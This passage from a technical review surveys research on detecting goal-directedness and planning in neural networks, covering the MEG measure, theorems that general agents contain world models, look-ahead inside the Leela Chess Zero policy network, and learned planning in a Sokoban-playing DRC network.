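MacDermott and colleagues report that the score for the true reward falls as the task gets easier, because more policies do well and success is weaker evidence of deliberate optimization. The last row is a slight exception. The score for an unknown function stays high because the policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, so a function that rewards only those squares predicts its behavior better than the true reward does. In the first row, the unknown-function score is lower than the true-reward score, which suggests that the algorithm did not find the best function.

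In the other experiment, the policy took random actions some of the time. When it did so 10% of the time, the score for the true reward was only 2.4, while the score for an unknown function was 26.1. At 50%, the two scores were 0.20 and 2.9. The low scores for the true reward probably reflect how MEG models incompetence. Its imperfect agents make mistakes that lose a lot of reward less often than mistakes that lose little, whereas these policies were as likely to err beside the cliff as anywhere else. A fairly competent system can thus score near zero for its real objective if its mistakes don't fit MEG's pattern.

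A high score, like a pass on the causal test, does not show that the system searches internally. A mouse with one built-in rule, "turn toward the smell", gets the full score of 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues hope to bring the method closer to the network's internals by using utility functions that take the network's hidden states as input. They also say that reverse-engineering a network's algorithm could reveal its goals more reliably, but in 2024 they judged this less tractable.

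### Objections, and measures for language models

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their objections rely on odd cases, such as a mouse that will end up in a black hole whichever way it moves, so that random movement is indistinguishable from optimal pursuit of the black hole. This case does little to undermine MEG, because when every policy yields the same utility, the family of predictions contains only the random policy and the score is zero whatever the mouse does. Rajcic and Søgaard reply to a similar case, a grid without cheese, that zero is also the highest possible score there, so all behaviors count as equally goal-directed. But a measure of evidence should give all behaviors the same score when behavior carries no evidence.

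Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about granularity is harder to answer. A tennis player may want to win, to win by a certain margin, or to win within an hour, and the same matches may fit all three goals. CliffWorld already has this problem, since the narrower goal predicted the policy better than the reward for which the policy was optimal. They also question whether the framework extends to several agents who respond to one another, because the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

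They are equally pessimistic about detecting goals from a network's internals. They trained up to 1,000 simple linear networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that goals leave no recognizable mark because so many different weights can implement the same goal. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because it used raw weights from very small networks, while most interpretability work uses activations.

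A system may score low on any behavioral measure because it lacks the ability to do the task. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore defines goal-directedness as the willingness to use abilities that the model has. The researchers first estimate a model's abilities in controlled settings, then calculate how well it could do on a larger task if it used them fully, and compare that with how well it does. They tested early-2025 models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI on four tasks and found that most were not fully goal-directed. Unlike MEG, this measure uses a goal supplied by the tester, so a low score could mean that the model has no goal or that it is pursuing another one.

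*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also changes the environment. The agent it studied kept its behavior when the researchers transformed a task without making it harder, and it handled instrumental goals. Harder tasks did affect the agent, as did irrelevant cues that resembled goals. Such cues make it harder to infer goals from behavior, because an agent drawn to a decoy can look as if the decoy is its goal. The researchers also probed the model's activations before and after it reasoned, to look for goal-related information.

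### Recovering the rules of the environment

Planning derives a policy from a goal and a model of the environment. Inverse reinforcement learning, whose mathematics MEG borrows, infers the goal from the policy and the environment. The remaining possibility is to infer the environment from the policy and its goals. If that works, the policy must contain the information that a world model would hold. Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behavior needs no such model, because the world is its own best model.

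*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. The proof covers decisions that do not influence the environment, such as a diagnosis or a forecast, and assumes that the best decision depends on how the environment behaves. The proof works by finding the mixtures of interventions at which the best decision switches.

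For example, a shopkeeper stocks either umbrellas or sunglasses and earns 1 if her stock suits the weather and 0 otherwise. An experimenter announces a lottery that brings clouds with probability q and certain sunshine otherwise. Clouds bring rain with some probability p, so her expected gain from choosing umbrellas over sunglasses is q(2p − 1) − (1 − q). If she switches to umbrellas at q = 0.625, then p must be 0.8. Repeating this with a clear sky in place of clouds would show whether clouds affect rain at all.

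If the agent's expected utility is within δ of the best possible, the recovered model is approximate. For small δ, the model's errors grow in proportion to δ, and it may omit weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also recovered causal models from simulated agents in randomly generated environments.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the environment fixed and varies the agent's goals. The environment has a finite number of states, at least two actions, and rules that never change. The agent sees the state and can eventually reach any state from any other. Each goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as "reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or an either-or combination of such sequences. A goal's depth is the length of its longest sequence. The agent must also be competent, meaning that for every goal up to some depth n, its chance of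 success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible policy.

Under these conditions, with n greater than 1, the policy alone determines an estimate P̂ of the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The error satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5, a perfect agent and goals of depth 101, the error is at most about 0.07. If the agent is only guaranteed to do half as well as the best policy, the bound rises to 0.10. For any failure rate below 1, longer goals can bring the bound back down.

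In the procedure, the agent chooses between two bets. Suppose a robot's push opens a sticky door with probability 0.7, which the experimenter does not know. The robot can ring a bell and then try to make the door open at most k times in ten pushes, or flash a light and then try to make it open more than k times. The two bets cover every result, and the robot's first action shows which one it prefers. At k = 6, the "at most" bet succeeds with probability 0.35, so a perfect robot flashes the light. At k = 7, the probability is 0.62, so it rings the bell. The switch at 7 suggests that the door opens with probability near 0.7, although the published algorithm subtracts 0.5 from k before dividing by ten and returns 0.65. A robot with δ = 0.5 could switch anywhere from 6 to 8. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome gives a full transition model.

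Depth matters because an agent that cares only about the next state has to know which action is best, but need not know any probabilities. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind reveals nothing about those probabilities. If all actions had the same effects, every choice would be optimal, whatever those effects were.

The experiment tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 random steps. With goals of depth 10, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.171 for the least experienced agents and 0.066 for the most experienced. At depth 600, the errors were 0.155 and 0.031. The procedure worked reasonably well even though every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The agents had explicit world models and planned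 with them, so the experiment shows that the procedure can extract an existing model, but not whether networks trained without one develop it.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomize their actions or see only part of the environment. For randomizing agents in a fully visible environment, the proof needs a failure rate below one half, because an agent can reach one half without revealing anything through its first action. In the door example, a robot that tosses a coin to choose between the two bets and then plays the chosen one perfectly succeeds half the time, which is always at least half as good as the best policy. The paper also shows that an agent only needs to be competent at goals with two alternatives, a much smaller set than all goals of a given depth.

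### Having a model and using it

In these theorems, a policy "contains" a world model if someone could calculate the model from the policy's choices. Richens and colleagues state that their result does not show that the agent uses the model, for planning or anything else. For example, a network could learn to imitate a planner's first action for each of the door bets. The procedure would then recover the door's probability from the network, even though only the planner had used that probability in a calculation. Interpretability researchers have found part of a transition model in the Sokoban network's weights, and that kind of evidence bears more directly on what a network computes.

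Richens and colleagues see advantages in working from the policy, because the procedure needs no access to activations and no labeled examples, and it applies unchanged to any agent that meets the conditions. They also warn that interpretability can become circular. Researchers often confirm a world model by editing the network's representation of the world and checking that the network's behavior adjusts sensibly. Richens and colleagues argue that assuming the behavior will adjust already amounts to assuming a causal world model. The warning has less force when researchers observe the adjustment rather than assume it.

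The procedure assumes a lot of knowledge about content. The experimenter must already have a list of the environment's states and actions, and must be able to give the agent goals in those terms. The procedure recovers how the environment actually behaves, within the error bound, and the agent may believe something different. To recover the agent's beliefs, Richens and colleagues assume that the agent acts near-optimally according to its own model, instead of assuming that it is competent in the real environment. That version presupposes that the agent has a model and acts on it.

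## Look-ahead in a chess network

Behavioral tests can show what a competent agent's choices imply about its environment, but not whether a network computes future moves before choosing its current one. Jenner and colleagues looked for that computation inside the neural network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine. The network was trained to win games rather than to be studied.

The full engine combines a neural network, which suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning, with a separate program, Monte Carlo tree search, which uses those suggestions to explore a tree of possible continuations. Jenner and colleagues studied only the policy network ("Leela" from here on), which processes a single board position once and gives a probability for every legal move. Any look-ahead they found would have to happen within its 15 layers. A bot that uses such a network without tree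 search has reached ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, which is below the best humans but far above most amateurs.

The network's training gives some reason to expect look-ahead. The network learned to match the moves that an earlier engine's tree search had favored, so it had to approximate in one pass what the search found by exploring many positions.

Leela is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It treats each of the 64 squares as a token, the way a language model treats a piece of text. Every square has its own activations at every layer, and components called attention heads move information between squares. At the end, the network scores a move using only the activations of the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on, called the target square. Jenner and colleagues guessed that information about future moves would be stored on the same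 kinds of squares.

### Choosing positions with a weaker network

Strong players don't look ahead in every position, so the experiments needed positions where heuristics were likely to fail. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a known best line for both sides. They filtered these with a much smaller and weaker Leela network, keeping a puzzle only if the weak network gave each of the solver's moves a probability of 10% or less and the full network gave each at least 50%. The weak network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the line was predictable and there was one definite future move to look for. About 22,500 puzzles passed.

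The weak network also helped choose the altered boards for activation patching. An altered board should differ in a detail that matters to a player who looks ahead but not to one who relies on simple heuristics. Adding an enemy pawn that attacks the target square would be a poor choice, because it would affect even a crude heuristic. For each puzzle, a program generated a few hundred boards, each with one small change, such as an added pawn or a knight on a different square. It kept those that cut the full network's probability for the winning move below 10% but hardly lowered the weak network's score for the same move. From these it picked the board that least changed the weak network's output across all moves.

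This filter measures difficulty for a network directly instead of relying on human ratings. But it isolates anything the strong network can do and the weak one can't. Leela has about 109 million weights and the weak network has 390,000, so Leela can also store far more heuristics. The filter makes look-ahead more likely to show up, but passing it is not evidence of look-ahead.

The filter also selects for sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original ones, the opponent replies by moving to the same square as the solver's first move, usually to capture the piece that just moved there. Most of the effects below are weaker in the other 17% of selected puzzles.

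### One puzzle, three tests

In one of the puzzles, White's only winning move is to put a knight on g6. Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook from d4 to h4. Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as a move, so the rook move is the third. If Leela chooses the knight move because it leads to this checkmate, information about h4 should affect its decision to play on g6.

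In the first test, Jenner and colleagues patched every square in every layer, one at a time, from the altered board into the original and measured how far the log-odds of the correct move fell. (The log-odds of a move with probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)).) In the knight puzzle, the altered board differed at h6. Patching h6 had the largest effect in an early layer, patching h4 became important in the middle layers, and patching g6 dominated in the late ones. The effects at h6 and g6 are unsurprising, since h6 is the only difference in the input and the network reads the score of the knight move partly from g6, but nothing about the architecture makes h4 important.

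The same pattern held across the dataset. In layer 10, patching the target square of the third move lowered the log-odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to turn a probability of 50% into 13%. For comparison, Jenner and colleagues took the most damaging of the 61 squares left in each puzzle after excluding the altered square and the targets of the first and third moves. Patching that square lowered the log-odds by 0.55 on average, which would turn 50% into about 37%. This comparison is demanding because they chose the most damaging square separately for each puzzle, while the third-move square was fixed in advance.

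The second test examines how information on h4 could reach g6. Each attention head has a table of 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers, which set how much each square takes in from every other square. When Jenner and colleagues patched the heads one at a time, L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12) had by far the largest effect. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest number in that head's table was the one that sets how much the first move's target square takes in from the third move's target square. In the knight puzzle, this entry connects g6 to h4.

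They then set that entry to zero and left the rest of the network unchanged. In more than 10% of puzzles, this lowered the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Zeroing the other 4,095 entries in the head together had a much smaller effect. Jenner and colleagues describe the head as moving information "backward in time", from a later move to an earlier one. The timing is also consistent with this, since the third-move square matters most around layers 10 and 11 and the first-move square becomes more important after layer 12.

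However, in the 17% of puzzles where the first two moves land on different squares, zeroing the other 4,095 entries did more damage than zeroing the single entry. L12H12 may do something else in those positions, or it may be specialized for sacrifices.

In a related experiment, Jenner and colleagues studied what happens after the third move. Some of Leela's 360 heads have attention that follows the way a particular piece moves, including 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. In the knight puzzle, blocking the rook heads from carrying information out of h4 should hide that a rook there would give mate. The connection to d4 would stay open, so that the network could still represent the rook move itself. They ran this test only on puzzles whose best line continued past the third move, which excludes the knight puzzle. The log-odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles tested.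 Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

The third test uses two probes to predict the third move. The first probe, whose design copies the way L12H12 compares pairs of squares, takes the first move's target and scores all 64 squares as possible targets for the third move. The second then predicts where the moving piece starts. In the knight puzzle, the correct target is h4 and the correct starting square is d4. After layer 12, the first probe found the correct target in 92% of puzzles it had not seen in training. The same kind of probe trained on a copy of Leela with random weights reached 15%, so most of the accuracy comes from what Leela learned.

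In *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, Jenner told Filan that the probing result alone would be suggestive but hard to interpret. He said the interventions were more robust but less obviously about look-ahead, and that combining the two approaches would have given stronger evidence. Subtracting the probe's direction from the activations often hurts Leela's play, he said, but so do other changes of similar size. He had no result in which adding a direction found by the probe made Leela choose a different move.

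A heuristic without look-ahead could also explain the knight puzzle, though the piece-movement result makes this explanation less attractive. The network might have learned that a knight sacrifice on g6 tends to work when a rook can reach h4. This heuristic uses only facts about the present board, but it would make h4 important and would need some component to carry information from h4 to g6. To fit the piece-movement result, it would also have to include what the rook attacks after it arrives. Covering thousands of varied puzzles this way would take a great many such rules, and all of them would have to store their information on the target square of the third move.

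Jenner and colleagues claim that the network looks ahead in "certain states" but don't describe the algorithm it uses. Some of the puzzles they selected show no effect, which Jenner told Filan was one of the main reasons to be skeptical. He also said that the experiments can't show whether the network starts from an attractive future checkmate and works out how to prepare it, or considers several present moves and evaluates what follows each. Only the second would be search. The paper followed a single line of play in each puzzle and did not test for search.

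### Longer lines and alternative lines

Cruz extended the experiments on the same network to moves further ahead and to positions with two good continuations. He found evidence that Leela processes information about moves up to the seventh. This count includes the present move and the opponent's replies, so the seventh move is the solver's fourth.

The evidence for look-ahead is weaker for moves further ahead. On a set of seven-move puzzles, probe accuracy fell with each later move by the solver. Accuracy for the seventh move was low, though still higher than that of a probe on a random network. Patching the target square of the fifth move had a noticeable effect in most types of five-move puzzle, but the size of the effect varied widely. The evidence is therefore strong for the third move and moderate for the fifth, where it depends on the puzzle, and the seventh move seems to be near the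 network's limit.

To explain the variation, Cruz labeled puzzles by which moves share a target square. The knight puzzle is a "112" because the first two moves land on one square and the third on another. L12H12 matters most in 112 puzzles. In "123" puzzles, where all three squares differ, no single head stands out. The same pattern appears at later moves in longer lines. In "11223" puzzles, the opponent answers each of the solver's first two moves on the same square, and the fifth move lands on a new square. Patching the fifth-move square has a strong effect in these puzzles. In "11233" puzzles, the fifth move lands on the same square as the opponent's fourth, and the effect almost disappears.

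Cruz concludes that L12H12 responds to a pattern of squares rather than to a particular point in the line. Leela may have a reusable look-ahead step that it applies to the third move and again to the fifth. It could equally have learned to recognize sacrifices, including those that follow other sacrifices. L12H12 matters more when the line ends in checkmate, while L12H17 matters more when it doesn't, mainly in longer lines. Cruz acknowledges that he cannot determine whether the behavior is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

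To study alternative lines, he selected 609 puzzles that had two roughly equal first moves and in which Leela gave each a probability of about one half. The first and third moves of the two resulting lines, A and B, landed on four different squares. Patching the square of B's first move consistently made Leela more likely to play A, and patching the square of B's third move often did too. The same held with A and B reversed. When both lines had the sacrifice pattern, L12H12 moved information backward along each line without mixing the two.

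This is good evidence that Leela represents parts of two lines at once, which goes beyond what Jenner and colleagues had tested, but weaker evidence that Leela compares them. The probabilities of all legal moves must add up to 1, so lowering B's score raises A's probability. Two independent pattern detectors, each raising the score of one first move, would produce the same result. To establish search, an experiment would have to show that each line's score reflects a prediction of how well the line turns out.

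Jenner described to Filan a small trial that comes closer. In a few puzzles, two different first moves led to checkmate. Intervening on one of them left Leela's estimate of its winning chances high, while intervening on both lowered it by more than the two separate effects combined. One would expect this if the network takes the better of two options, or registers that either is enough to win. But Jenner called it something they had "tried once", and they never turned it into a full experiment because such puzzles are hard to find automatically.

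### Forgotten puzzles

Jenner and colleagues used only puzzles that Leela solves. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examines puzzles that Leela solves at an intermediate layer but gets wrong in its final output.

They used a technique called the logit lens, which shows what a network would output if it stopped early. To read the preferred move after layer 10, for example, they set the contributions of all later layers to zero and passed the result to the network's normal output stage. The readouts are meaningful enough to play chess. In a tournament between them, the readout from layer 10 had an Elo rating of 1,082 and the one from the penultimate layer 1,670, against 2,268 for the whole network. (Elo is the standard rating scale for chess players.)

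The readouts don't converge steadily on the final choice. In one puzzle, the right move is a rook sacrifice that wins material. The readout gave it at least 61% in every layer from the fifth to the second-to-last, peaking at 88%. The final output gave it only 12%, and gave a higher probability to a rook move that gives up nothing. Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle forgotten when the correct move is the top choice at some intermediate layer but not at the end. They filtered the Lichess puzzles much as Jenner and colleagues had, and also required Leela to give more than 50% to each of the solver's later moves once the earlier ones were on the board. The 2026 version of their paper reports 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones.

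An intermediate layer could pick the right move in a forgotten puzzle by luck, because the early readouts are biased toward captures and 78% of the correct moves in these puzzles are captures. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the three tests for look-ahead on the forgotten puzzles.

All three gave results similar to those for solved puzzles. Patching the target squares of the solver's future moves had an unusually large effect, which faded after layer 11. Zeroing the single entry in L12H12 lowered the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of forgotten puzzles. In 61.6%, it lowered the log-odds more than zeroing the other 4,095 entries together. Probes found the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles.

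They also estimated how often puzzles involve look-ahead, counting it as present if patching the third-move square did more damage than 95% of patches on random squares. Of the puzzles they could test, 85.9% met this criterion. To check whether the intermediate answer depended on look-ahead, they took 2,068 of these puzzles in which the correct move ranked first at the penultimate layer. Zeroing the L12H12 entry displaced it from first place in 29.9% of them, compared with 9.8% for zeroing the rest of that head. Zeroing both that entry and a matching one in a second head, L13H3, raised the figure to 44.4%.

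Look-ahead therefore runs in most forgotten puzzles, but fewer than half of the cases in this last test provide evidence that it *produced* the intermediate answer. Sandmann and colleagues treat the figures as lower bounds because information about the future move may also travel by other routes. That seems reasonable, given how much cutting a second route added to them. But some intermediate answers may still come from heuristics that happen to favor the right move.

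In forgotten puzzles, the network estimates the solver's chance of winning at 21.6% on average, compared with 63.0% in solved ones. We might expect a higher estimate if the network had fully worked out a forced win. Sandmann and colleagues reply that the estimate predicts the result of the moves the network is likely to play, and in these puzzles it is likely to play the wrong move. After the correct move, the estimate rises to 75.6%.

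### A preference for safe play

The correct line involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% Leela instead chooses a quiet move, one that neither captures nor gives check. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers had learned a bias toward safe play, which would help in most games because most moves that give away a piece are bad.

To measure it, they borrowed definitions from Stockfish 8, an older chess engine whose programmers wrote formulas for properties such as king safety and threats. For each layer, they calculated how much its preferred moves would change a property on average:

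Δc = Σ_m π(m) × [c(after m) − c(before)]

Here c is the property, the sum runs over the legal moves m, and π(m) is the probability the layer's readout gives each move. Suppose a readout gives 70% to a move that improves king safety by 10 points and 30% to one that reduces it by 20. The result is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, a slight preference for safety. Across 10,000 positions from ordinary computer games, the early and middle layers favored attacking moves. The late layers increasingly favored moves that protected the player's king and reduced the opponent's threats.

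This shows a correlation between depth and caution, so Sandmann and colleagues also intervened. They calculated which direction of change in the activations would most increase the network's preference for reducing the opponent's threats. They then used a technique called steering to push the penultimate layer's activations the opposite way on all 64 squares. They chose the strength on a general set of 10,000 puzzles and tested it on the forgotten ones. After they removed the puzzles shared by the two sets, steering recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

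On the general set, steering raised the share of solved puzzles from 88.6% to about 92.4%. Leela solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed, but failed 129 it had previously solved. Pushing the activations in random directions helped far less, so the gain depends on the direction of the push.

A simpler explanation to rule out is that steering just makes the network play more aggressively. Most puzzle solutions are aggressive, so this could raise the score without restoring any answer the network had already computed. Some of the improvement must work in roughly this way, since with steering the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before.

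Sandmann and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that this explanation is incomplete. First, they measured how closely each of Stockfish's properties tracks captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves. Properties that track them closely tend to work better for steering, but three of the four safety-related ones worked better than this relationship predicts. Second, they tried steering at layer 2, long before the solution normally disappears. In the forgotten puzzles that this recovered, the readouts from the intermediate layers hardly changed, and about three quarters of the gain appeared in the final layer. This is more consistent with steering weakening the override than with it strengthening the solution in earlier layers.

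The case for a safety preference is therefore fairly strong, though incomplete. Sandmann and colleagues haven't identified the mechanism that implements it, and they ran the causal experiments on only one network. They did find forgotten puzzles in four other Leela networks.

They also checked whether the network was simply reproducing its training target. Since Leela learned to match the results of tree search, they ran the same kind of search on every puzzle to see what that target would have been.

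| Probability on the correct move | Solved puzzles | Forgotten puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Training target (mean) | 95.3% | 93.1% |
| Penultimate layer (median) | 46.9% | 26.2% |
| Final layer (median) | 79.5% | 15.9% |

The training target strongly favors the correct move in both solved and forgotten puzzles. The final layer moves the output closer to this target in solved puzzles but further from it in forgotten ones. Removing the late layers would thus make Leela worse overall. Sandmann and colleagues think the forgotten positions probably never came up in training, so the network applied a preference that works in most positions to some where it doesn't.

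### Present but not decisive

In one forgotten puzzle, look-ahead favors the right move, but Leela plays another. The side to move can force checkmate on its second turn, but Leela gives the right first move a probability of only 5.8%. When Sandmann and colleagues zeroed the L12H12 entry that carries information back from the future move, the probability fell to 1.0%. The look-ahead pathway therefore raises the odds of the right move about sixfold, but other parts of the network contribute more to the scores of other moves.

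Probing, patching and ablation would all detect look-ahead in a case like this, because the network uses information about a future move when it scores the present one. But that information may not change the score enough to decide which move the network picks, since everything else that feeds into the same output also affects the score. To find out, researchers have to compare the highest-scoring move with and without the pathway, as Sandmann and colleagues did at the penultimate layer.

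The original experiments could not have revealed a difference between the move found by look-ahead and the move Leela chose, because Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that Leela solved, where the two always matched. This restriction was sensible, since it is hard to look for a future move in the network without knowing which line it might be following. But their results therefore describe how look-ahead works when it succeeds, and leave open how often the network acts on it.

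Because of this gap, someone who tested only the bare network's moves would conclude that it could not solve any of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. But when Sandmann and colleagues restored the external tree search and let it examine just eight positions, the engine played the correct first move in 53.7% of the puzzles. This rose to 75.3% when they instead gave the search the penultimate layer's move preferences, before the final layer could override them.

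## Planning in a network that plays Sokoban

The chess experiments located information about future moves, but not the algorithm that uses it. Researchers have come closer to finding an algorithm in a much smaller network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the network's design. Later researchers trained their own copies and examined them, first with probes and interventions and then by studying the weights.

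Each level is a walled grid with four boxes and four targets, and the player can push boxes but not pull them. In most of the later work, the player receives a reward of 10 for finishing a level, 1 for putting a box on a target, −1 for taking a box off a target, and −0.1 for every step.

The design is called a deep repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. Its memory has the same layout as the board. The standard version has three layers with 32 channels each, and each channel is a grid with one number per square. To update a square, a layer combines the numbers at that square and its eight neighbors, using the same weights everywhere on the board. The network runs through its three layers three times before each move and carries its memory over to the next move. Each run is called a tick. The network has about 1.3 million weights, slightly more than a hundredth as many as Leela.

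Guez and colleagues trained the network using only reward, without giving it a model of the rules or any component built for planning. They took what they called a behaviorist approach, judging planning by whether the network performs well on unfamiliar levels, learns from little data and improves with extra thinking time.

After a billion training steps, the network solved 99% of new levels of ordinary difficulty, compared with 56% for a network whose structure imitates a planning algorithm. Its performance fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven boxes, although it had trained on levels with four. These results make memorization unlikely, but many general heuristics together might produce them without planning. The effect of thinking time is more direct evidence of how the network computes.

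### Time to think

Guez and colleagues tested for planning by forcing the trained network to do nothing for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The board did not change, so the network received no new information, yet it solved about 5% more levels of medium difficulty. A network with a conventional memory, which is not laid out like the board, did not improve.

Later papers usually give the gain as 4.7 percentage points, but they differ on how long the network waited. Taufeeque and colleagues, who retrained the network in 2024, say six steps, and a follow-up paper from 2025 says ten. Both credit the figure to Guez and colleagues, whose paper reports only the rounder number. Six steps is probably right for the 4.7 figure, because the 2024 paper reports that after six steps of waiting, 6.87% of levels became solvable and 2.23% stopped being solvable, a net gain of 4.64 points.

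The effect of waiting was modest. For half of all levels, the outcome was exactly the same with and without the wait. With the wait, the network solved another 19% in fewer steps and 5% by a worse route. Waiting longer than 16 steps slightly reduced the solve rate.

The extra time seems to help mainly by preventing hasty moves. In the levels that only the waiting network solved, the network without a wait put its first box on a target about four steps too early. In one of these levels, the network without a wait moved box C first, then blocked box B's path while pushing box A to its target. After waiting six steps, the network moved A first, which left room for B and C.

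A network can have a plan without showing this signature. Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a ResNet, which has no memory between moves. It can't benefit from waiting because it would repeat the same calculation at every step. Yet a probe could read its future box movements about as well as the DRC's, and the plan took shape from layer to layer within a single pass. The test therefore detects planning only if it continues over time.

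### Pacing

The trained network sometimes walks in a circle back to where it started without touching a box. Every step reduces its reward, so training ought to have removed this behavior. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 such cycles on medium levels and suggested that the network uses them to gain computing time.

Most cycles begin within the first five steps of a level, when a mistake is most likely to be fatal. Forcing the network to wait for six steps at the start removed about 75% of these early cycles. In another test, the researchers made the network stand still when it was about to begin a cycle, for as many steps as the cycle would have taken. In at least 60% of cases, it then followed the same path as in the original run for 30 steps or more.

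They also used a probe to follow the plan during cycles. At the start of a cycle on a hard level, the probe's score for predicting the network's later box movements was 51%, compared with 68% at the same point in other levels. The score then rose by 0.96 points per step during cycles and 0.60 elsewhere. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because a poor plan has more room to improve and the researchers matched the steps by time but not by plan quality.

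A retraining experiment avoids that problem. The original network could not stand still, so Taufeeque and colleagues trained new networks that could, with a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving. Networks trained with a lower penalty for standing still did so more often, but the total number of steps spent in cycles or standing still stayed about the same. This would be expected if most of the cycles had been a way to wait.

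None of this requires the network to represent that it is waiting. A probe trained to detect whether the agent was in a cycle scored 31%, not far above the 13% from always answering yes.

### Reading and changing the plan

Bush and colleagues trained their own DRC and looked for the plan in its memory. For each square, their probes predicted the direction of the agent's next approach and the direction of the next box push, or "never" if there would be none. Each probe received only the 32 numbers that one layer stores at that square. These probes did far better than probes given the raw board, and adding the numbers from neighboring squares helped little. So the network stores each piece of the plan at the square it concerns.

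The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues watched these routes develop over the first few ticks. Some grew forward from a box, others grew backward from a target, and several grew at the same time. In some levels, the arrows first traced an obvious route that a wall blocked, then switched to a longer one that worked. In others, two boxes swapped targets. Bush and colleagues took these changes as a sign that the agent evaluates its plans. They compared the process to a parallel form of bidirectional search, which searches forward from the start and backward from the goal until the two searches meet.

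The pictures are suggestive, but the researchers chose them as examples. A more systematic measurement showed that, over 15 extra ticks of waiting, the plan decoded by the probes moved closer to what the agent eventually did.

To test whether the agent uses the plan, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long solution. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the direction for the desired move to the first square of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. In the last layer, this worked in 98.8% of levels that tested the agent's path and 80.6% of those that tested a box's path, compared with 27.8% and 4.1% for random directions of similar size. In the first layer, the gap for box paths was much smaller, with the probe's directions working in 56.2% of levels and random directions in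 31.5%.

The researchers also followed the network through the first 50 million steps of training. Versions whose plans were easier to read benefited more from extra time before acting. This correlation links the plans to the benefit of extra time, but many abilities improve together early in training, so the two may have improved independently.

Taufeeque and colleagues tried a harder test in 2024. They used ordinary difficult levels instead of specially built ones, and found that simply adding a probe's direction no longer worked there. Instead, they made the smallest change to the activations h that would raise the probe's score for the desired direction to a chosen value α:

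h′ = h + (p / ‖p‖²) × max(0, α − h · p)

Here p is the list of weights the probe uses for that direction, and h · p is the direction's score. If the score is below α, the added term raises it to exactly α; otherwise, nothing changes. They also set the scores for the other directions to zero.

Their probe for box directions had an F1 score of 86.4%. (F1 combines the share of a probe's positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases it finds.) It predicted box movements 50 steps in advance with at least 90% accuracy. But changing the probe's output changed the box's direction as intended in only 49.3% of cases. In many of the failures, the intended push would have trapped the box against a wall, and the network avoided it despite the edit. The success rate rose to 82.5% when the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked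 without trapping the box.

The lower figure measures how reliably an experimenter can impose a particular move. The higher figure is better evidence that the network uses the representation at all, since avoiding a ruinous push is consistent with planning. However, taking the best of three attempts also makes success easier. When the experimenters imposed a poor plan and then stopped intervening, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it, which a network replaying a stored list of moves would not have done.

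### The plan in the weights

Probes can pick up information that a network doesn't use along with information that it does. In *Interpreting learned search* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues examined all 96 channels of the 2024 network by hand and found that many represent the plan directly. For example, a "box-down" channel has a high value at each square from which the network is going to push a box down. The researchers call 59 of these path channels: 20 for box movements, 10 for agent movements and 29 that combine several directions. The other 37 mostly mark the positions of objects, pick out the next action, or have no known meaning.

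Some path channels cover roughly the next ten steps, and others cover steps from about 10 to 50. This lets the network plan two visits to the same square. If one box will move right across a square and another will later move down across it, a long-term channel holds the second move until the first is over, and then the second move passes to a short-term channel.

The plan grows through kernels, small grids of weights that determine how a channel's values at a square and its neighbors affect that channel or another one. Suppose a level has one box and a target below it and to the right. The box can reach the target by two equally good routes, going down and then right, or right and then down.

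In the second tick of the first step, parts of both routes are already visible. The network's encoder, its input stage, has marked the squares next to the box and the target with possible directions. On the box's square, the down and right channels are about equally strong. Over the next few ticks, extension kernels lengthen these segments one square at a time, forward from the box and backward from the target. Some kernels continue a segment straight ahead, and weaker ones start a turn. Signals from walls and targets stop the segments from growing too far.

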